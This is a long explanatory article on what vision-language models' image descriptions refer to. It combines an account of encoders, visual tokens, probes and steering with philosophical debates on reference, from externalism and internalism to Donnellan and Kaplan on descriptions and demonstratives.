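# What the Image Descriptions of AI Models Refer To

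## How a model turns an image into a description, and what the description could be about

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Chat assistants that accept photographs contain one. People use these models to caption pictures, answer questions about charts and documents, and describe surroundings for people who cannot see them. Given a photograph of a living room, a model may produce "There is a brown dog on the sofa."

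If a visitor to the house said this, they would clearly be talking about the dog they saw. It is less clear what the model's description is about, because the model never encounters the dog and only processes numbers. This question belongs to the theory of reference, the branch of philosophy that studies the relation between an expression and the thing or kind of thing it stands for. Philosophers developed the theory for human speakers, and how much of it applies to models depends a good deal on how a model turns a photograph into a sentence.

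### From pixel values to a sentence

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a brown dog on a sofa and types "Describe this image". Light from the dog fell on the camera's sensor, and the file records how much red, green and blue there was at each point. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, works on images of 896 by 896 pixels, so its input is an array of about 2.4 million numbers.

The model cuts this array into small square patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Gemma 3's vision encoder, a neural network with roughly 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and then repeatedly updates each vector based on the others. The vector for a patch that contains only brown fur therefore comes to depend on the muzzle next to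 it and the cushion underneath. According to the textbook account in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the resulting vectors capture both local details and the overall structure of the image.

Gemma 3 then averages the vectors in blocks of sixteen, which leaves 256, and a projection converts each one to have the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, stand for patches of the image inside the language model. The words of the user's request also become vectors, and the two sets form a single sequence.

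From here on the model does what any language model does. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the system picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. *LRCP* (2026), which describes this sequence of encoder, projector and language model as the design of most current systems, gives the probability of a whole description as

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, Y_{1:j-1})$$

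where $F^v$ are the visual tokens, $F^t$ the tokens of the request, and $y_j$ the $j$-th token of the description, which is $L$ tokens long. After "There is a brown", the model might give "dog" a probability of 0.93, "puppy" 0.03 and "cat" 0.002 (the figures are invented). With different visual tokens "cat" might have come out on top.

The overall route is the same across models, but the details vary. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token, and extra visual tokens feed into the first three layers of the language model. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also pool patches before projecting them.

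Older programs for producing referring expressions started from an object. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) goes through the best known of them, Dale and Reiter's 1995 algorithm. The program receives an object to describe, picks properties that distinguish it from the other objects around it (cup, red, on the table), and stops before putting them into words. The referent is stipulated from the start. A vision-language model has no such step, so if its sentence has a referent, something other than an entry in the program must give it one.

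### Training on captioned images

The parameters that do all this come from training on pairs of images and captions. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the quantity that training makes small as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{img}})$$

with the sum running over the tokens of the caption. If the caption has "dog" at some point and the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the total; if the model gave it 0.01, the token adds 4.6. Dogs appear nowhere in this formula. It scores the model against what somebody wrote.

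A model can learn to describe images even when only the projector, which connects its vision encoder to its language model, is trained. Krojer and colleagues did this in controlled experiments, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged. An automatic judge gave the captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a finished commercial-grade model of similar size. The method still worked, though less well (4.4), with a vision encoder that had learned from images alone, without any text. Much of what the model needs to use "dog" correctly therefore seems to be in place before it sees its first captioned image: the language model has the word's relations to other words, and the encoder has something that separates dogs from cats.

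Some of the captions used in training come from people describing images on a screen. In *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), Deitke, Clark and colleagues asked annotators to talk about each image for 60 to 90 seconds, transcribed the recordings, and had a text-only language model tidy the result. They gathered captions for 712,000 images, averaging 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, an older standard collection. Other captions are written largely by another model. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team took images and their accompanying text from the web and had an earlier vision-language model write fuller captions, using that text as a guide. *OpenVision 2* (2025) reports using model-written captions on a larger scale. A model from the LLaVA family wrote new captions for all of DataComp-1B, a web collection, and these were used to train vision encoders.

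These writers had different connections to the dogs they described. An owner who posted a photo with the line "Bella on the couch" knew Bella, while a paid annotator had seen only the picture, and the recaptioning model received pixel values and perhaps the owner's line. Any account on which a model inherits reference from the people who wrote its training text has to trace that reference through all of these sources.

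During caption training, Deitke and colleagues also randomly dropped out parts of the text signal and left the image signal intact, to make the model rely on the image. Without some such pressure, the model can rely on common word patterns instead, because "sofa" is a likely word after "a dog on the" whatever the picture shows. The same patterns allow mirages, which are confident descriptions of images that nobody supplied.

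### Looking inside: probes and steering

As the network turns pixels into a sentence, it computes intermediate numerical values called activations. Researchers have two main ways of finding out how these relate to dogs.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. To build one for dogs, researchers collect activations for pictures with and without dogs, then look for a direction $v$ in activation space such that the projection of an activation $h$ onto $v$ is high for the dog pictures and low for the rest. If the probe also sorts new pictures correctly, the activations contain information about whether a picture shows a dog. Paperno points out that this proves only that the two classes are separable in the activations, and that the model may still not use the difference.

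Steering tests whether the model uses a direction $v$ in its computation. The experimenter replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, lets the rest of the computation run, and observes how the output changes. A random direction of the same length serves as a control. In experiments that Paperno reports, adding a direction for an object's position changed a model's answer about where the object was in 75 to 94 percent of trials, and control directions had much less effect. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes the same method applied to street scenes. The steered concept changed in the description and the rest stayed accurate, at least in the examples chosen for display.

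How interpretable visual tokens appear, though, depends on the method used to read them. Krojer and colleagues compared the tokens with stored vectors for words in full sentences. Across 15 models, an AI judge found 68 percent of the tokens interpretable by this method, compared with 32 and 24 percent of the same tokens by two older methods. The older methods' low scores were therefore weak evidence that the tokens carried nothing readable. The new method's higher score does not yet provide a theory of what the tokens represent.

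### Five things the sentence could be about

Each stage of the process provides a candidate for what "There is a brown dog on the sofa" is about, and there is also a sceptical option. The candidates differ in what would make the sentence false.

| If the sentence is about | it is false when |
|---|---|
| the dog, or the room it was in | no brown dog was on that sofa when the camera took the picture |
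| the depicted scene (what the picture shows, whether or not anything like it exists) | the picture does not show a brown dog on a sofa |
| the pixel array | the array lies outside a certain set of arrays |
| the activations | the network is not in a certain internal state |
| nothing | never; it is not true either |

What a retouched photograph shows can differ from what was in the room. Suppose somebody photographs an empty sofa and pastes in a brown dog. A model's sentence describing a brown dog on the sofa would be true of the picture but false of the room. If the dog had been there and its owner had edited it out, the same sentence would be true of the room but false of the picture.

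On the pixel reading, it is hard to say even what would make the sentence true. An array of numbers is not brown and cannot lie on a sofa, so the sentence would have to be shorthand for the claim that the array belongs to some set. If the set contains the arrays in which people would see a brown dog on a sofa, the pixel reading is very close to saying that the sentence is about the depicted scene. If the set contains the arrays to which the model responds with "brown dog on the sofa", the sentence can hardly ever be false, which is strange for a description.

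Similarly, if descriptions are about activations, a model that describes a picture of a cat as showing a dog would be saying something true, as long as its "dog" state was active. Users' objection that the animal is a cat would be irrelevant. On the sceptical option, the string only looks like a claim, so these users would have nothing to disagree with. This doesn't refute the three less ordinary readings, but anyone who adopts one of them has to accept what follows from it.

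### Why a cause need not be a referent

Asking what produced a description doesn't settle what it is about, because everything in the causal chain helped produce it. That includes the pixel values and the activations, which are the last link before the words, but also the lamp that lit the room and the annotators whose captions shaped the model's parameters. A driver who glances at the fuel gauge and says "the tank is nearly empty" is talking about the tank, although the needle prompted the remark.

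In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) trace the general point to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, using the example of a dog. A dog causes brain activity by way of reflected light and an image on the retina, and causation alone does not determine which of these the activity represents. Causation alone also fails to account for errors. If a horse in poor light causes the same activity, then by the causal test the activity represents "dogs or badly lit horses", so responding to the horse this way no longer counts as a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

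Steering therefore gives good evidence about what causes the model's output, but that evidence doesn't by itself determine what the output is about. Facts about the input don't determine this by themselves either.

### Five cases

Five situations put the candidates under different kinds of strain.

1. The photographed dog. A user supplies a photograph of a real dog on a real sofa, and the model describes it correctly.
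2. The generated dog. The picture comes from an image generator. It shows a brown dog on a sofa, and no such dog ever existed.
3. The misreported cat. The picture shows a cat and the model reports a dog. This is an object hallucination, a report of an object that a supplied image does not show.
4. The missing picture. A user asks about a picture but never attached one, and the model describes a dog anyway.
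5. The steered report. A researcher alters the activations, and a dog turns up in the description.

In the first two cases, the model does the same kind of thing. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes the same point about text. A language model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and a sentence about Frodo Baggins with "the Shire". One answer concerns the real world and the other a novel, but the model does the same kind of thing to produce both. If the descriptions of the photographed dog and the generated dog differ in what, if anything, they refer to, the difference has to come from outside the computation.

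Misreports can have specific causes. In *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, Trott describes a study that gave models conflicting inputs, such as a picture of a cat with a caption calling it a dog. When asked about one of the two, models tended to report whichever source they generally favoured. Qwen2.5-VL favoured the caption on one group of image collections and slightly favoured the image on another. A model that wrongly answers "dog" when asked about the picture may therefore be reporting the caption accurately.

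The steered report also comes from a real experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) splits the activations of a vision encoder into many features, each of which responds mostly to one kind of thing. The researchers gave the model LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they turned up a feature for pencils, the poem took on pencil-like attributes and eventually became only about pencils. They also raised a thousand features one at a time and asked the model to say in one word what the white image showed. The average similarity between the answer and the pictures that normally activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. On the same measure, random pairs of picture and label score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283.

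### Words, internal states and meaning

The question "What is the description about?" can be asked of the words, the states inside the model, or the model as a speaker. People often shift between these questions, even though their answers can differ.

Following Saul Kripke, philosophers distinguish semantic reference from speaker reference. Semantic reference is what an expression stands for in the public language, whatever its producer intends, while speaker reference is what the producer intends to pick out with it. If someone sees Rex asleep, mistakes him for Bella and says "Bella is asleep", the name refers to Bella, but the speaker is using it to talk about Rex. Semantic reference requires little of whatever produces the words. A printed sign that reads "Beware of the dog" contains a word for dogs even though the sign has no thoughts or other internal processes.

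The content of an internal state is how it represents things as being, which determines when the state is accurate. The state that carries the content is its vehicle. A vehicle need not resemble what it represents, so a typical activation vector, with about 4,000 components, could represent a dog, just as the three-letter word "dog" does. The argument that a model can only be about numbers because it has only numbers inside confuses vehicle with content. The same reasoning would imply that people can think only about neurons. Whether the model's states have content is a separate question. Landau and Keren note that engineers call almost any useful internal encoding a representation, whereas philosophers also want the state to play the right kind of role in the system. A model might even have a state with the content "cat" and still output "dog".

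What the model means, if anything, is a question of speaker reference, which requires a speaker with intentions. Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model has no communicative intent, because it does not know that a person asked the question or will read the answer. He was writing about text-only systems in late 2022. He also argues that the model has no access to an external reality against which its words might be measured, but this is weaker for a model whose output depends on a photograph. His argument about intent is harder to dismiss, because a model can process a photograph without knowing that anyone will read its description. If he is right, nobody meant a particular dog by the sentence, but "dog" is still the English word for dogs.

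## What the general words in a description refer to

"Dog" is a general word. It applies to every dog, and picks out a particular one only with help from the rest of the sentence. When an English speaker writes "dog", the word refers to dogs. This is less obvious when a vision-language model writes it, because a string of letters can look like a word without being one.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. It was Gödel who proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything about anyone. The question is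 whether a model's output is more like Luke's message or the ants' trail.

It is easy to see why someone might side with the ants. A model that learned from text alone has never seen or tasted an apple and couldn't sort apples from oranges. It has had only the forms of words to work with, and the form of "apple" doesn't determine what the word stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer with an argument from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's head. Applied to "dog", the argument runs as follows:

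1. What a word refers to depends on the history of its use in a language community, and the user need not know much about the referent.
2. The word "dog" in a model's training text has such a history, and the history leads back to dogs.
3. The model takes the word over from that text in a way that preserves its reference.

If all three premises hold, "dog" refers to dogs when the model writes it. Mandelkern and Linzen think externalism removes the most tempting reason for denying this, but they don't claim to have proved it.

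### Why history matters

The first premise comes from Kripke and Putnam. An older view, which Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* traces to Frege and Russell, is that a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Luke's case is a problem for this view. Suppose all he has read about Peano is one false sentence crediting Peano with the incompleteness proof. The description Luke associates with "Peano" fits Gödel, but he still refers to Peano when he uses the name.

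In Kripke's alternative, somebody first fixes the reference of a name by pointing at its bearer or describing it, and speakers then pass the name along. Someone who learns the name "Richard Feynman" this way can refer to the physicist without being able to tell him apart from Gell-Mann. Kripke thought words for kinds work in much the same way. In his example, we imagine somebody introducing "gold" for whatever substance makes up all or nearly all of certain samples. "Dog" would likewise stand for the kind of animal its early users applied it to.

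Putnam reached a similar view by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. People there call it "water" too. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, the two populations believe the same things about their liquids, but their words refer to different substances because each population has been using the word for a different liquid.

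Another of Putnam's examples concerns people who can't tell elms from beeches. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, because "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it. Part of the explanation is that ordinary speakers defer to experts about which trees count. Similarly, when a model reports a dog in a picture of a cat, the description is wrong because the history of the word "dog" makes it refer to dogs. This deals with Fodor's disjunction problem for the model's words, but it doesn't explain how the people in the chain came to refer to dogs in the first place.

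Not every philosopher of language accepts Kripke's account. Descriptivists have revised their theory in response to cases like Luke's, and Gareth Evans proposed a different causal theory, on which a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch argues that Evans's theory would give much the same result for models. Evans was thinking of information in the form of beliefs and similar mental states, but a model's statistical data about the text around a name could also count. Those data come from human texts, so their dominant source would be whatever the writers were writing about.

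### What training passes on

The second premise is fairly safe for text that people wrote. Dog owners and paid annotators both use ordinary English words, so they can pass on "dog" and "couch" with their usual reference. It is harder to tell whether the premise holds for captions written by other models, on which Qwen3-VL and OpenVision 2 partly depend. If the earlier model's words refer, the later model can inherit their reference in the same way. But reference can't begin with a machine-written caption, so the argument works only if the reference traces back to human text.

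Some words also have more than one history, which makes them harder cases than "dog". In the preprint of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that a model may belong to many language communities, and that this may leave some of its references indeterminate. A model trained on British and American captions might describe a plate with "a biscuit" on it, and the word's history doesn't settle which baked good it refers to.

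Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Kripke required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as others did. For example, if someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark, the name no longer refers to the emperor in that use. If models have no intentions, they seem to fail this requirement. Koch quotes another philosopher, Mallory, who objects on these grounds that the machine does not secure the causal chain by intentionally repeating the name.

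Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two versions of the condition. The demanding version requires a speaker to intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, and Luke's case already rules it out. The modest version requires only an implicit intention to go along with the community's use, of the kind one might credit to a small child. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have such an intention, and warn against asking more of models than of children.

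Koch thinks that models' words can refer without intentions, and he assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. His argument depends on distinguishing between picking up a name and using it later. People mostly use names automatically, without thinking about how others use them, so later uses require only that the speaker not intend to depart from the established use. Picking up a name requires more, because something has to ensure that the new use continues the old one. In people an intention does this, but Koch argues that a language model's design can do it instead, since training makes the model use words as its training text does. The aardvark problem can't arise for a system that can't decide to rename things.

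A model's general words may not always have their ordinary reference, because users can rename things for it. If a user types "From now on, call cats dogs" and the model then describes a picture of a cat as showing a dog, "dog" seems to refer to cats for the rest of that conversation. Koch's account can allow this, because a speaker's stipulation can override a word's ordinary reference. Without such a stipulation, the word keeps its ordinary reference and the same description is a mistake.

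Another worry is that Koch's condition is too easy to meet. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. It answers every question by retrieving a reply that people wrote in advance, and most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. Yet it reproduces words as those people used them, so by Koch's standard its "dog" refers to dogs. This seems right for semantic reference, which even a printed sign can have, but it means that showing that a model's words refer falls far short of showing that the model understands them.

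### Using a word, as well as copying it

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) asks whether models use words meaningfully, as ordinary speakers do, which is a somewhat higher bar than producing strings that have a meaning. He argues that philosophers have been mistaken to rely mostly on theories of how mental states get their content. A speaker joins a system of meanings that already exists, so a model might pass the tests for meaningful speech even if it fails the tests for contentful thought.

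Grindrod tries out two theories of linguistic meaning. The first is Evans's later account of names, which divides the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers deal with the named thing directly, can recognise it, and add to the shared information about it. Consumers rely on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we still use it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers too. They have taken in the information that goes with a name and can rephrase it and answer questions about it, but they depend on people to maintain the connection between the name and its bearer.

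Evans, however, also required speakers to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, which Grindrod drops. The intention served to settle which of several meanings an ambiguous word has on an occasion. Mandelkern and Linzen offer a useful alternative. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", "kiwi" could refer to a fruit or a bird. The surrounding text often settles which, and so can the model's activations, because the vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. A picture could also help. If a model writes "There is a crane by the river" about a photo of a building site, and then mentions the steel beam hanging from it, there's little reason to look for an intention before concluding that "crane" refers to a machine.

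Grindrod's second theory is Ruth Millikan's. On her account, a word belongs to a lineage of copies, and people keep copying it because it is useful to speakers and hearers. Speakers keep saying "dog" because hearers respond in suitable ways, and hearers keep responding because doing so benefits them often enough. This history of copying gives a particular use its meaning, so the speaker's state of mind at the time need not matter. The ants' marks don't belong to any such lineage, because the usefulness of "Peano" had nothing to do with the path the ants took.

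To separate large models from very simple ones, Grindrod adds that a word's function should help explain why the word appeared on this occasion. He thinks a program that picks each word based only on the previous one fails this test, while a large model passes because its training makes it sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word. This is plausible, but it is partly an empirical claim about what models learn. Grindrod also grants that a word's function explains a model's use of the word differently from a person's.

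### The internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, agree that the question matters in practice. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography doesn't refer to anyone, it is hard to say that the biography gets Peano's life wrong. But they reject Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. As internalists, they hold that meaning depends on the minds of language users and that words work as instructions to those users' cognitive systems.

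Baggio and Murphy first object that the argument covers only names and words for kinds. It is unclear what the history of "democracy" would trace back to, or what "here" could refer to when a model has no obvious location. This restriction is fair, but the argument still covers "dog" and probably "sofa". Koch extends it to words that people could introduce by pointing at samples and meaning "things of this type", and he includes social kinds such as money. "Brown" may work similarly, although Baggio and Murphy doubt that adjectives in general do.

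They also argue, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, that it is people who refer, not words. On this view, "lion" refers to nothing until somebody uses it in a phrase such as "that lion". The ants' trail and Luke's message give us exactly the same data, and we respond to them differently only because we suspect that Luke meant something. They ask how we know that a virus on our phone didn't produce the message.

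We may not know the origin of the message, but this doesn't show that its origin is irrelevant. A banknote's origin can make it a forgery even if the note fools everyone. Mandelkern and Linzen set speaker reference aside and ask only about the words. Someone can deny that a model refers to anything and still hold that "dog" has its public meaning in the model's output.

Baggio and Murphy have a better objection, which applies even if history does settle what "beech" refers to. They argue that history can do so only because of something in speakers' minds, such as their willingness to let botanists correct them. In their view, models lack the cognitive systems that play this role. An externalist could reply that human speakers already maintain the practice of using the word, and that a model only adds further uses to it. Whether this is enough for the model's words to refer depends on what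 it takes to belong to a language community, and neither side has a precise account of that.

Mandelkern and Linzen's main evidence of membership is that chatbots converse in apparently ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with the world only through a screen of text. If Izzy learned to write messages about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks isolation rules out reference, but it is less helpful on membership, since Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants things (one of his messages is a request to get out). Baggio and Murphy consider models highly atypical members at best. Mandelkern and Linzen mention Lederman and Mahowald's way around the dispute, which is that models aren't members but their words refer anyway, because the models are causally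 sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible.

Baggio and Murphy finally propose, as a compromise, that a model's text can be about the same subject matter as if a person had written it, even though the model refers to nothing. Users would then have most of what they wanted from reference, because "There is a brown dog on the sofa" would be about a dog on a sofa and they could check it against the picture. The remaining disagreement is over whether the model's own use of a word like "dog" contributes anything to what the text is about, or whether that depends entirely on how people use English.

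### What images add

The argument so far would apply equally to a model that had never processed an image. A vision-language model can sort pictures of apples from pictures of oranges, which removes one of the sceptic's examples. But if externalists are right, the model didn't need this ability for its word "apple" to refer to apples. The ability changes only how often the model applies the word correctly.

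It also complicates Grindrod's view of models as pure consumers. Recognising things is part of what Evans expected of producers, and a model can recognise dogs in photographs. It can even help introduce a new word. A user can upload a picture of an unfamiliar toy, name the toy, and have the model use the name in later replies. But the user fixes the reference in that case, and a description that only one user reads adds little to what the community knows.

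A more ambitious proposal is that the connection between images and words could itself establish reference, without help from the history of the words. It draws on experiments that compare models trained separately on text and on images. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, took fourteen language models and fourteen vision models. For each concept they averaged a vision model's vectors over many pictures, and a language model's vectors over many sentences containing the word. They then looked for a way to map the first set of vectors, $A$, onto the second, $B$:

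$$\Omega = \arg\min_{R} \lVert RA - B \rVert_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top}R = I$$

The condition on $R$ allows the map to rotate or reflect the vectors but not to stretch them, so it preserves distances and angles. A good fit is possible only if the two spaces have a similar shape, with dogs close to wolves and far from teapots in both. The researchers fitted the map on 70 percent of the concepts and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 words and phrases as possible answers. In the best combinations, a correct word was among the 100 nearest about 64 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the baselines. It was among the ten nearest at most about 20 percent of the time. The 100 nearest words roughly cover a broad class of meanings, so in many of these successes the map found the right class but not the exact word.

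The language models were BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2, all now old, and within each family the larger ones aligned better. Li and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model must be modelling the world, at least when the vision models are trained without labels, since the world is the only thing their training data have in common. However, the best results came from ResNet models, which had learned to sort pictures into categories that people chose. The models that had learned only to fill in missing parts of images ranked last of the three families. Even for these, Li and colleagues averaged over pictures that people had already grouped by concept. Human categories may therefore account for some of the match.

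Anders Søgaard, one of the paper's authors, has argued that a system with such a map could ground its words in visual representations of their referents, and so acquire reference. Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, raises three objections. The first is that the alignment methods contaminate the system with meaning from outside. This might happen in the experiment, where people supplied the pairs of words and pictures used to fit the map. The second is that similarity of structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Putnam's Twin Earth shows why it isn't sufficient. Photographs of the two liquids would look the same and yield the same vectors, so the two words for them would align equally well with both sets of photographs, but the words refer to different substances. Luke's use of "Peano" suggests that similarity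 isn't necessary, because he had no picture of Peano to align with anything.

Eichholtz's third objection is that the vectors lack the right historical and normative relations to the things they supposedly refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that training text provides the history. But if it does, "dog" already has its reference before anyone aligns the two spaces, and the alignment isn't needed to provide it. The alignment is more useful for explaining how models learn to apply words to pictures. If text and images lead to similar structures, it is less surprising that Krojer and colleagues needed to train only the projector.

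### From the kind to the particular dog

If the externalist argument works, it works in all five cases. "Dog" refers to dogs whether the model is describing a photograph, a generated picture, a cat it misreports as a dog, or a picture that nobody attached. It also refers to dogs in the steered report, because the researcher changes which word the model produces without changing the word's history. That reference is part of what makes the bad descriptions bad, since a word that referred to nothing couldn't misdescribe a cat.

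For the same reason, we can't tell from the reference of "dog" which descriptions are connected to an actual animal. The word's history connects it to dogs in general, and the dog on the user's sofa may have played no part in that history. The history also doesn't show that any activation inside the model represents dogs, since Blockhead's words would have the same reference even though it contains only a list of stored replies.

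## Which particular object a description picks out

Even if "dog" refers to dogs, "There is a brown dog on the sofa" isn't about any particular dog. It is true if any brown dog is on the sofa, and it would stay true if somebody swapped the dog for another brown one. But a model usually says more than this. It might add "The dog on the left is asleep", or answer a question about two dogs with "That dog looks friendlier". Each of these sentences seems to be about one particular animal. If it is, something has to connect "the dog on the left" or "that dog" to that animal and not to another just like it.

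### Reference by fit

On Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, "The dog on the left is asleep" claims that exactly one thing is a dog on the left, and that it is asleep. With $F$ for "is a dog on the left" and $G$ for "is asleep", this is

$$\exists x\,(Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \to y = x) \land Gx)$$

No part of the formula stands for a particular dog, so the sentence has the same content whichever dog is lying there. The sentence is false if there is no dog on the left, or if there are two. At most, the phrase refers to the one thing that fits it. It also depends on context, because the world contains countless dogs to the left of something, and only the picture limits which ones count.

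Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington (2015), in *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model*, built reference by fit into a program that finds objects in photographs. The program has a separate classifier for each word. Given a phrase, the classifiers for its words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ score every candidate region $i$ of the image, and the program multiplies the scores:

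$$P(I=i \mid w_1,\dots,w_k) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{j=1}^{k} P(I=i \mid w_j)$$

where $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. The word "the" then selects the region with the highest result. Suppose a picture shows two similar dogs. "Brown" and "dog" give both regions 0.5, while "left" gives them 0.9 and 0.1 (the figures are invented). The results are 0.9 for one region and 0.1 for the other, entirely because of "left".

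The program chose the right region for 65 percent of the phrases in a collection of short descriptions and 43 percent in a collection of longer ones. Unlike Russell's formula, it always selects a region, even if the picture shows no dogs. That region is only part of the picture, so the program picks out a dog only if the region does.

### Descriptions that don't fit

The philosopher Keith Donnellan thought that fit explains only one of two ways people use descriptions. A speaker who uses a description attributively says something about "whoever or whatever is the so-and-so" (quoted in Cohen, *Donnellan*, 2008). A speaker who uses it referentially wants to help the audience pick out someone or something the speaker already has in mind. At a party, a guest might ask "Who is the man drinking the martini?" about a man whose martini glass holds only water. The question is still about him, although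 the description doesn't fit.

Suppose a picture shows a fox on the left and a model writes "The dog on the left is asleep". If a person had written this, we would take it to be about the fox and correct the word "dog". It is harder to read the model's sentence this way, because what Donnellan called referential use depends on what the speaker has in mind. Kripke treated such uses as cases of speaker reference, and held that the semantic reference of the phrase is still whatever the description fits. If he was right, and if models have no intentions, the model's phrase "the dog on the left" refers to nothing.

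Users could still work out which animal the sentence is about, because the part of the picture that shows the fox led the model to write about an animal on the left. This link doesn't depend on whether the description fits the fox or on the model's intentions. Demonstratives are the words most often thought to depend on such a link.

### Pointing at the wrong portrait

"That dog" is a demonstrative phrase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what "that" refers to depends roughly on the speaker's pointing or intention to refer to a particular object. Kaplan, whose work is the usual starting point on demonstratives, argued that demonstratives refer directly. The object's appearance and the speaker's gesture help pick it out, but they don't determine which object we mean when we consider how things might have been. For example, if someone points at a brown dog and says "That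 dog could have been black," they mean that the same dog could have had a black coat.

In his best-known case, as Seltzer quotes it, Kaplan points behind him, without looking, at the place where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung. He says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Unknown to him, someone has replaced Carnap's picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Kaplan has Carnap's portrait in mind, and his description fits it. But most people think he has said something false about the portrait of Agnew, because that is what he pointed at.

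Kaplan later gave the speaker's intention a larger role. He held that if someone looking at Fido says "that dog" but accidentally points at Spot, who is standing nearby, the phrase refers to Fido. This needn't change the verdict about the portrait, since the speaker in that case wasn't looking at either picture.

When a user uploads an image to a model, the upload largely takes the place of pointing. Suppose a user means to attach a photo of Bella, attaches one of Rex by mistake, and asks "Is that dog a puppy?" The user has Bella in mind, but the reply depends on the photo of Rex. If the model answers "That dog is fully grown", the natural way to check the answer is to find out whether Rex is fully grown. Some models can also do something like pointing. Deitke and colleagues, for example, trained Molmo to give the coordinates of objects in an image.

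A speaker who points at a picture may be referring to the picture or to what it shows. In Kaplan's case "that" refers to the portrait, but a visitor could point at the same portrait and say "That man resigned in 1973". *Demonstratives on Pictures* treats such uses as counterexamples to Kaplan's theory and notes that they matter for computer systems in which users point at images on a screen.

On Kaplan's view, the wrong noun can also keep a phrase like "that dog" from picking out anything. Lepore and Ludwig compare this view to a picture with an arrow attached. The arrow gives a direction, and the picture filters out whatever doesn't match it. So if a model writes "that dog" about a cat, the phrase picks out nothing, although "that" alone could have picked out the cat.

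### The twin dogs

Bella is a dog with a twin, Bonnie, who looks exactly like her. Their owner photographs each of them on the same sofa in the same light, and by coincidence the two photos match at every pixel. A model that always chooses the most probable next token gives both photos the same description, which includes "That dog is healthy". Bella is healthy, but Bonnie has a heart condition.

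The sentence seems true in response to Bella's photo and false in response to Bonnie's. If so, the causal route through the camera can explain the difference, since light from Bella produced one file and light from Bonnie produced the other. Fit can't explain it, at least as long as the description mentions only what a picture can show. Nothing in the model can explain it either, because the activations are the same in both cases.

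A defender of fit could include the causal route in the description. Only Bella fits "the dog whose light produced this file" when "this file" refers to Bella's photo. But the two files have the same contents, so the defender has to explain how "this file" picks out one of them without relying on fit. There is also no sign that a model writing "that dog" has such a description available.

Evans would have accepted that each photograph is of a particular dog but denied that this is enough for thought about that dog. He criticised what he called the photograph model of thought, on which a thought is about whatever object is causally connected to it in the right way. In his view, the thinker must also know which object the thought is about. Someone looking at a live dog normally meets this condition because they can locate the dog and keep track of it. A model can locate Bella in the picture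 but usually can't locate her in the world, so it would probably fail Evans's test. John Campbell's condition is stricter still, since he holds that a demonstrative requires conscious attention to the object.

These are conditions on thought, and words may refer under weaker ones. If the user types "This is Bella", the model can write "Bella is healthy" and rely on the user's name for the dog. The name would still refer to Bella if the user had uploaded Bonnie's photo by mistake. "That dog" isn't already tied to one animal, so its reference has to come from the occasion on which it is used, and the photograph is the most obvious thing that could determine it.

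### How a model keeps two objects apart

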